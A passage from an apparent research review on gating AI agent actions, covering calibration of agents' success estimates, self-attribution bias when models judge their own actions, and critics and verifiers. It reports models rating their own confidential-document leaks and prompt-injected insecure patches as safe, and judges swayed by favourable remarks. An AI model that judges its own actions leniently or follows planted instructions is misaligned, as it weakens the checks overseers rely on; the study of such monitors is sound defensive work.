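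Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude's expected calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 because its estimates fell closer to the success rate of 27%. But its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates distinguish successes from failures, fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its estimates were still 45 percentage points too high at the end.

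Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern. They asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success early on, but then became worse at it than when they started, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they completed and more slowly, but steadily, on tasks they failed. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at ranking as they went. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

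The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate assessor read the record. Either difference could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. For someone designing a gate, the direction matters less than whether confidence in successful runs diverges from confidence in failed ones, and in both studies it often did not.

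### Looking for bugs, or just correcting the numbers

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the post-task assessor that its job was to find problems, and asked for the probability that the patch was correct only after it had looked. In one case, a patch that ultimately failed had added a single line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer, asked only whether the patch was correct, found the change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and found that a later function would still drop the identifier.

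The bug-finding prompt lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. The share of failed tasks that received a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The models also agreed with each other less often, but were right more often when they did. In their forecasts before the task, all three agreed on pass or fail for 87% of tasks and were right on 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% and were right on 38% of those. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

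A prompt like this could help in two ways. It might lower every estimate, which improves calibration whenever estimates are too high, or it might lower the estimates for bad patches more than for good ones. Only the second gives the harness new information. For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it was only subtracting a constant. Kaddour and colleagues compared this with Platt scaling, which needs no second review. It takes past scores with known outcomes and fits the curve

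```
corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))
```

by choosing the a and b that best match the outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it brought the ECE down to 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. GPT's estimates were almost 40 points too high and the prompt removed only 12, while a fitted curve can remove whatever is needed.

That 0.01 does not show that the scores would work as a gate, because a rising curve cannot change their order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. Calibrated forecasts that rank this weakly are probably all fairly close to 35%.

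The prompt seems to have helped the other two models tell bad patches from good ones. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant, with only 22 and 27 successes to compare, but the catalogue example shows how a bug search could produce such a difference.

### Other ways to estimate success

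Asking an agent to state its confidence as a number takes the least effort and works with any model. The survey by Lin and colleagues covers several alternatives. One is to sample several answers and measure how far they agree, which multiplies the computation needed. This is harder to apply to actions, because two different database queries may return the same result, and the same command may do different things on different days. Another method uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, if the provider reveals them. A third trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

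Nobody can yet rank these methods with much certainty. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), earlier studies had not systematically compared the main families under matched conditions across a range of agents and datasets. The most promising results come from methods that use the whole record of a run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits an estimator to features such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed during the run. The estimator outperformed the baselines on eight benchmarks. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) needs no training. It breaks the claim that the task succeeded into smaller claims, rates each against evidence in the record, and combines the ratings. For the branch clean-up, the smaller claims might be that every deleted branch had been merged and that the command touched no other branch. The method gave substantially better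 calibration than simply asking for a number.

Plain stated confidence can predict success less well than a count of the agent's steps, which is informative when failing runs drag on. Lin and colleagues compared the two on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. For runs by Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.53 for the agent's stated chance of success. With Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, the latter meaning that higher confidence went with failure. Recalibration then gave Llama's forecasts an ECE below 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant.

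These are small models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that required looking up several articles, its stated confidence ranked the runs by likely success better than the step count did, but was much worse calibrated. So whether an agent's stated confidence adds useful information has to be measured for each use.

Two results from these experiments matter for gates. First, an overall ECE can be low because errors at different steps cancel out. On the same lookup questions, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together brought the overall ECE close to zero but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. Second, Lin and colleagues also located the first wrong step in each ALFWorld run that had one. At that step, Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's averaged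 84%, which was about Llama's usual level. Only 10% of those Qwen runs and 8% of those Llama runs succeeded.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Lin and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on human preferences, the usual way to turn it into an assistant, can make its stated confidence less reliable. Rewarding the model for accurate forecasts should make that confidence more reliable.

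In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on ALFWorld. At every step the agent wrote an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and the final result of an attempt served as the label for every step in it. The reward for a confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it has a useful property. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

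```
p × (1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²
```

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. The agent therefore gets the highest reward by stating the true probability, and overstating or understating it lowers the reward.

Hathidara tried four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of attempts. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that failure is common. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

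Ranking also improved. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Training also changed which signal predicted success best. In a version that learned from recorded runs, the model's word probabilities were better than its stated confidence in all three test environments before training, but worse in all three afterwards. In a simulated shop, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.46 to 0.85, while that of the word probabilities fell from 0.81 to 0.43.

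### Easy tasks and good attempts

An agent can get a high AUROC just by knowing which tasks are easy. Suppose it succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. It states a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the easy task and 10% for every attempt at the hard one. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, but its estimates don't distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail within either task.

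Hathidara measured the two abilities separately. The between-task AUROC replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count. The within-task AUROC compares confidence on successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the example, the between-task AUROC is 0.90 and the within-task AUROC is 0.50. For the ALFWorld agent over the first three steps, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. The within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable gain in any variant. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the study could have missed a modest within-task improvement.

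The training method partly explains the result. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the group has no good and bad attempts to compare, and the reward moves the agent's confidence for the whole task towards the shared outcome. The clearest improvement came at the first step, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so at that step the agent can do little more than recognise the task.

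A second text game, TextWorld, was a partial exception. Within-task ranking improved in the first three steps, but only from slightly below chance to about 0.51, and the gain disappeared over the full run.

Between-task ability is enough for deciding which jobs to give an agent and which to give a person. A gate's decision is harder because it concerns one particular action in a task already under way. Suppose an agent runs the branch clean-up for ten teams with similar requests and repositories. In nine cases its command matches only merged branches, and in the tenth it also matches three unmerged ones. If the agent bases its confidence only on the fact that such clean-ups usually go well, it gives all ten commands 90%. A gate with a threshold of 80% then releases all ten, and a gate with a threshold of 95% blocks all ten. To stop only the tenth, the gate needs information that differs between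 the commands, such as the result of checking each branch name against the list of merged branches.

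## Why models judge their own actions more leniently

A model can assess the same action differently even when it has the same evidence both times. In the branch clean-up, the harness could ask the agent how risky the deletion is straight after the agent proposes it, or it could paste the command into a new conversation with the same model and ask the same question there. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues compared such arrangements in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own. They named this tendency self-attribution bias.

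### The same action in three positions

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar and colleagues used three formats:

- Same turn: the model produces an action and rates it in a single response.
- Previous turn: the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
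- Fresh context: a new conversation starts with a user turn that contains the action, usually without naming its author. This is the baseline.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest released in August 2025. In one coding test, models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated their correctness out of ten. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from a maintainer, that asked for unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this prompt injection, then asked how risky each patch was or whether to approve it. Two further tests concerned computer use. One consisted of 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scams. In the other, an agent handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward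 confidential documents to outsiders.

In the fresh context, the correctness ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, so they ranked a working patch above a failing one in 99 of 100 random pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same turn and to 0.92 after a previous turn, because the ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, which are the ones a gate has to stop.

In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. That ratio alone does not give the gate's false-negative rate, which could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. In the same-turn format, the planted comment is still in the model's context when it rates the patch, so the injection may cause some of the leniency.

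The risk scores for computer use sometimes changed completely. Claude Opus 4 rated some real disclosures of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer still. They matter a good deal for a gate with a threshold. Lowering every score by half a point changes few decisions, whereas a fall from 10 to 0 releases the action under almost any threshold. (The researchers left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, so the remaining cases may overstate the average leniency.)

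### Position and stated authorship

Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its risk ratings when Khullar and colleagues tested it in fresh contexts. They described the same insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's, or as nobody's in particular, and a given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn and the model really had written it.

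*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and rated the resulting sets. Every set used the same prewritten sentences, so no model could recognise its own style. All ten models rated sets labelled "your own selection" higher than sets labelled as the work of another language model. The average difference was 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale and was about the same whether the label was true or false.

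The two results are close relative to the scales used. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of Chae's scale, and half a point is 5% of Khullar's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only about 2% of the range and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Labels therefore probably have a small effect, at least on matters of taste. Removing the words "your own" from a review prompt has no downside, but it would not remove the larger effect of position.

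Nobody has established why position matters so much. One possibility is that models mark their own turns internally. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports such a marker in some of the 25 models it examined, but not in twelve others. When the researchers copied the marker into a user's message, the model claimed the message as its own. This shows that a model can represent authorship separately from the visible labels, but not that the marker makes the model's ratings more lenient.

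Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases, longer reasoning did weaken it. They suggest this happened because the harness discards the hidden reasoning afterwards, so the conversation the model later reads is less like the one in which it wrote the code. They tested only one model on one task, so stronger reasoning models may behave differently.

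### Why tests on fixed examples miss the problem

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed collection of actions, because they can label the collection once and reuse it. This is off-policy evaluation, since the actions come from other models, people or old records. In on-policy evaluation, the judge rates actions that the same model has just produced. In deployment, an agent that reviews its own actions always works on-policy.

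The correctness ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 on patches from elsewhere, even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that the format does no harm. Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches and their own in the previous-turn format, and ratings rose most when the judge and the author were the same model. If the wording of the follow-up question had caused the leniency, ratings of other models' patches should have risen as much.

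The paper is inconsistent about which model judged the patches, which weakens the comparison of the AUROC figures. A caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating them as the outsider, while the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. If the caption is right, part of the gap between 0.99 off-policy and 0.89 on-policy could come from using two different judges. The fall from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.89 in the same turn does not have this problem, because both figures are on-policy.

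Suppose a developer tests a same-conversation reviewer on old deletion commands, finds that the dangerous ones score about 8 out of 10 for risk, and sets the gate to block anything above 6. If the agent rates its own new commands three points lower, similar deletions will score about 5 and the gate will allow them, even though the reviewer passed the developer's test.

Fixed examples can also suggest the opposite bias. When ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written but that were presented as their own, three became more lenient and seven became harsher. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. Other off-policy tests did show leniency. According to *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a predecessor of the 2026 paper, models that researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated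 the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Fixed examples are still an easy way to compare reviewers, but a self-reviewing agent's error rate has to be measured on its own new actions, rated in the format that the gate will use.

### Preferring one's own text and missing one's own errors

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote over text by someone else. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three models compared and scored news summaries written by themselves, other models and people. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person, and the models that were better at recognising their own summaries tended to favour them more. Such studies compare different texts, so a judge may prefer its own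 because it is better. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the action the same and moving it to a different part of the conversation.

Much of the measured self-preference may be uncertainty about which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with an extra control. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer when that answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's equally bad answer and measured again. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over all the experiments, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference was still 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended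 instructions.

Chae and colleagues likewise found no overall self-preference when the story sets had no labels, after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between sets. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded against specific criteria, and found it was stronger when they recognised the output as their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 ranks. The size of self-preference therefore depends heavily on the judge, the task and the method of measurement. A fresh context may not remove it, because the judge may still recognise its own style.

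Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a different failure, in which a model leaves an error uncorrected in its own turn although it would correct the same error in a user's message. Tsui planted errors such as "the answer is 3" after the question "what is 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The self-correction blind spot is

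```
blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn
                  / share corrected in the user's message)
```

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own turn instead of a user message. A model that corrects 80% of errors in user messages and 28% in its own turn therefore has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models not specially trained for reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to training data, since typical examples in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction. Models trained on long chains of reasoning, where such words are common, had little or no blind spot.

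Tsui tested whether models would correct themselves as they continued writing, without asking them to judge anything. The blind spot is large for planted errors and small in reasoning models, whereas self-attribution bias is usually weakest for planted actions and persists in reasoning models. Both effects depend on whose turn the text appears in, but they probably do not share a single cause.

Tsui also took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, and they might have caught more if Tsui had asked them to look for mistakes. Even so, the 64.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of an agent's everyday errors that a fresh context would reveal.

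Models seem more willing to accept a correction when someone else has found it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as writing everything in capitals. For each draft, they offered a fix that a program had confirmed to work. The model that had written the draft, still in its original conversation, rejected 15.3% of the fixes, and a different model in a new conversation rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the drafting model to 2.7 points more, so the study detected no self-preference. The comparison is rough because the models judging in new conversations differed greatly in strictness, and the study used only mid-tier models. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that an agent will usually accept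 a specific objection, such as "three of these branches are unmerged", even if it would not have raised the objection itself.

### What a fresh context can repair

Khullar and colleagues consider the bias relatively easy to avoid, because the harness can copy the record and the proposed action into a new context and ask for the rating there. Asking in the same conversation is tempting because it is simple, and it is cheap because the provider can reuse computation already done on the conversation. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment, asked the researchers whether models go easier on themselves than on other models. The ratings the researchers posted under the paper's summary showed hardly any leniency in a fresh context, but clear leniency in the previous-turn format.

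The evidence that a fresh context finds more errors is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in several ways. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The fresh session's advantage was statistically robust only over the second review.

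In the first version of the paper, Song also claimed a significant advantage over a single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run might not be unedited model output. The comparison is also weaker because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean. Song planted the errors, so the test was partly off-policy and might have missed some of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

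The benefit of self-review also varies between models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own draft, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude, which took more than twice as long on each task, had already done more checking while writing.

The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found shows that a fresh context does not always make assessments accurate. Their assessors did not share a conversation with the agent that wrote the patch, so self-attribution bias in Khullar's sense should have been weak or absent. Yet the assessors' AUROC for finished patches was only 0.51 to 0.58, compared with the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context.

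The difficulty of the patches probably explains much of the difference. Khullar's models received the relevant files and wrote each patch in a single pass, so failed patches may often have contained visible faults. Kaddour's agents worked for up to about 15 minutes on harder problems whose solutions spanned several files, so their failed patches are more likely to look reasonable. The judges may also have seen the real solutions to some of SWE-bench's older public problems during training. Ties also contributed in Gemini's case, because it gave many finished patches a chance of success close to 100%.

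There is also some reason to doubt the 0.99 figure. Wu noticed in the posted ratings that almost all the other models gave GPT-5's patches lower average scores than those of GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model. That would be odd if their ratings tracked correctness closely. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is better evidence than the 0.99 because it comes from comparing formats within one experiment. A fresh context alone is not enough reason to expect a reviewer to reach 0.99 on a new agent's work.

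A fresh context also doesn't correct mistakes that the worker and the assessor both make. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested separate review agents on code with known bugs. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The models came from different companies, so a different model can repeat the same mistake when the evidence is misleading.

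What the harness copies into the fresh context can also affect the verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave agent judges remarks that the work had gone well or badly, always contradicting the judge's earlier verdict. On SWE-bench Verified, favourable remarks overturned 36% of correct verdicts. On the four other sets of tasks, they overturned between 5% and 34%, and unfavourable remarks had more effect. An agent's favourable report on its own work could have the same effect, which is one reason to show a deployed reviewer only part of the record.

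In the branch clean-up, a reviewer with a fresh context would not see the agent's earlier statement that the user obviously meant the shared server. But it would still read "clean up old branches", and because it is the same model, it might make the same guess. Suppose the model misreads such requests 20% of the time. If the agent's and the reviewer's misreadings were independent, both would misread 4% of requests. If the wording causes the misreading and the reviewer repeats nine in ten of the agent's mistakes, both would misread 18%, and the review would catch only a tenth of the agent's misreadings.

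## Critics and verifiers that check work independently

Developers can make a check more independent by giving the reviewer a fresh context or by changing the model, the evidence or the objective. A critic is a model that judges another model's plan, action or output. A verifier checks the work against evidence outside the agent's own judgement, such as a test suite or the state of a database.

### What makes a check independent

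Suppose the agent in the branch clean-up proposes to delete all 14 branches because it wrongly classifies them all as merged. Asking the same model to check the proposal in a fresh context removes its leniency towards its own actions, but it may repeat the error. A different objective can help a little more, because a model told to find a branch worth keeping is more likely to look up each name than one told to finish the clean-up. A different model can also correct mistakes that come from the first model's training. Different evidence can remove the most errors, because the server's list of merged branches doesn't depend on any model's judgement and contains only 11 of the 14 names.

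Evidence ranks first because only evidence can correct a mistake that every available model makes. The order of the other three is less certain and probably varies with the task. The evidence must also be relevant to the question. For example, no list on the server shows whether the user meant the shared branches.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a different model adds. They had 37 open models answer nine sets of questions and judge each other's answers. If the first model keeps trying until the second accepts an answer, the eventual improvement is

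```
gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct)
       − (share of all answers that are correct)
```

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a second model checks them. If the second model accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 32 of the wrong ones instead of 12, the gain is only 3 points.

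Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when the checker came from a different family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often the checker accepted wrong answers. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own, perhaps partly because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, which left little for a second pass to find. The tests covered only question answering, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size when models check agents' actions.

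Even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors coincide more often when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Replacing LLMs with another kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster type of judge and found that LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. Contradictions, such as a model accepting both a claim and its opposite, can reveal errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent error shared by all the judges produces no contradiction.

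### Tests and checks of the resulting state

Four kinds of check are common:

| Check | Reads | Returns | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or state check | The finished work or the state it left behind | Pass or fail | Writing the checks | Misses what nobody thought to test |
| Formal check | A specification and the action's expected effect | Satisfied, or the condition that fails | Writing the specification and exposing the program's state | Enforces a wrong or incomplete specification |
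| Trained critic | The task, the record and one step | A score, often with a reason | Training data, then a small model call per step | Rejects useful steps unlike its training examples |
| Prompted general model | The task, the record and one step | A verdict and an explanation | A large model call per step | Raises false alarms and shares the agent's errors |

A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference solution passed. The audit overturned 26.8% of the patches. Some of these may have been acceptable alternatives, because a request does not always specify every detail of the reference solution's behaviour. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes such results to tests that never run the changed code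 and tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After the run ends, the verifier explores the application, lists what the task required, and then chooses which screens, files or database records to read. It treats the agent's statement that it saved a note as asserted evidence, which it can use to decide where to look but not to conclude that the agent met a requirement. It can base that conclusion on attested evidence, which it gets by reading the saved file.

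On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, a model that judged each run in a single pass accepted 27.9% of the failed runs, a checking script written by a model accepted 25.9%, and VeriCUA accepted 13.9%. But VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of all runs. If those count as rejections, it rejected 28.7% of the successful runs, compared with 25.0% for the single-pass model and 21.9% for the script.

Sun and colleagues treated the benchmark's own checks as correct, but such checks can also be wrong. On three other benchmarks, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that the built-in checks accepted more than 20% of the runs that the paper's more elaborate verifier marked as failed.

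### Checking an action against a specification

A state check made after the run comes too late for a payment or a deletion. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe VeriSafe Agent, which checks a phone agent's actions before they take effect. GPT-4o first translates the user's request into logical rules. A request to book restaurant R for today before 7 pm becomes roughly

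```
restaurant = R  AND  date = today  AND  time < 19:00  AND  table available
    → reserve
```

The app's developer declares which facts the app can report, such as the restaurant's name, and how each button changes them. When the agent tries to press the booking button, ordinary code compares those facts with the rule. If the agent has opened the wrong restaurant, the check blocks the booking and returns the failed condition to the agent.

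The researchers tested the system on 150 correct runs and 150 runs that no longer matched the request because they had altered it. At its best, the system wrongly flagged four of the correct runs (2.7%) and missed one of the altered ones (0.7%). An agent completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks alone, 19 with the system's feedback, and 23 when the system could also use rules from earlier successes. GPT-4o prompted as a critic did not help the agent complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed alone. When GPT-4o judged actions in advance, it also wrongly flagged 60% of the correct runs on the complex tasks.

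The system uses a language model once per task instead of once per action, so checking a long task takes little more computation than checking a short one. But it needs every app's developer to cooperate, and the researchers had to annotate commercial apps by hand. If GPT-4o misreads the request, every later check enforces the misreading, and one wrong condition can halt a task that the agent would have completed.

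A less obvious weakness is that the strict check still depends on a self-assessment, because the agent itself marks which actions are critical. The system firmly blocks only those. For any other action it gives a warning, and the agent can proceed by proposing it again.

### Critics that read each step

Most software has no specification and no developer willing to write one, so many systems use a critic instead. In *Coati* (2026), a phone agent entered two copies of an item on an order form instead of three. Before the agent submitted the form, a critic model compared the screen with the task and detected the mistake, and the agent corrected it.

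Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a small critic that reads the task, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action, then returns a reason and a yes or no on the action. Examples of bad steps are scarce, so the researchers made about 150,000 by altering good ones, for example by choosing the wrong button or ending the task early. On 738 actions that people had labelled, the critic was right 68.0% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 at 68.2%.

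They then let the critic send actions back to a small agent, which had up to three attempts at each step. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. With GPT-4o as the critic, the agent tended to do worse than with no critic.

This is hard for step critics partly because a useful step may not visibly advance the task. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a setting has made no error that matters. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models have difficulty telling such exploration from mistakes. The scoring rules can make this easier or harder. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write criteria for each programming problem, such as which files the agent should change and how many steps it should need. Such criteria can reveal wasted effort, but none of the example criteria concerns what the agent is allowed to do.

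The critic in Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), *When Actions Go Off-Task*, needs no special training. A quick model call first approves actions that are plainly part of the task. For the remaining actions, a longer analysis predicts what each would do and explains any problem so that the agent can try again. The critic gives a single verdict on both permission and usefulness, flagging an action if it follows someone else's instructions, has unauthorised or unwanted effects, or does nothing for the user's task.

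The reported precision and recall on 2,264 labelled actions imply a false-positive rate of about 7% and a false-negative rate of 23% with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The rates were about 25% and 14% with GPT-5.1 Instant, the cheaper model the researchers used in live runs.

In the live runs, the critic flagged 16% of steps and took about 7 of the 28 seconds per step. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, success fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's agent, and hardly changed for a third. Despite frequent false alarms on the labelled actions, the critic reduced these agents' success on ordinary tasks little or not at all, probably because 78% of the flagged steps ended with a corrected action. In separate tests, the critic also made prompt injections much less likely to succeed.

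### Code review at OpenAI

The largest published deployment of a critic is probably the code reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It reads pull requests (changes proposed for the main code) and comments on faults. OpenAI trained it for this task as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Earlier reviewers were mostly given only the changed lines, perhaps with some surrounding code, while this one can search the whole repository and run code. When OpenAI gave an ordinary GPT-5 model the same access, the model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than it did without that access.

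The company deliberately put precision (the share of comments that are correct) ahead of recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds). Developers ignore a tool that wastes their time, so a comment should appear only if its expected value is positive:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than about a 27% chance of being correct. A comment about a typo that would waste 5 minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly correct. For an action that could destroy a colleague's work, even a small suspicion would justify an objection, because the harm prevented is so large. The settings that suit a code reviewer may therefore raise too few objections for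 a check that authorises actions. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks when it trains models to write code, because it would rather have false alarms there than missed errors.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's cloud coding agent had written entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures measure whether people find the comments useful. They don't give a false-negative rate, because nobody counts the faults in code that the reviewer passed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes, but they don't give a number.

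The reviewer works in a separate context with its own objective and can gather its own evidence, but it uses the same underlying model as the code writer. In a test on known faults, it found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in the model's own code. Reducing its reasoning also lowered its performance more on the model's code. Shared errors could explain both results, although the faults that remain in the model's code may be harder to find. OpenAI's conclusion that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code seems slightly too favourable.

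### When an accurate critic does harm

The code reviewer comments on finished work, but a critic that interrupts an agent partway through can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the record.

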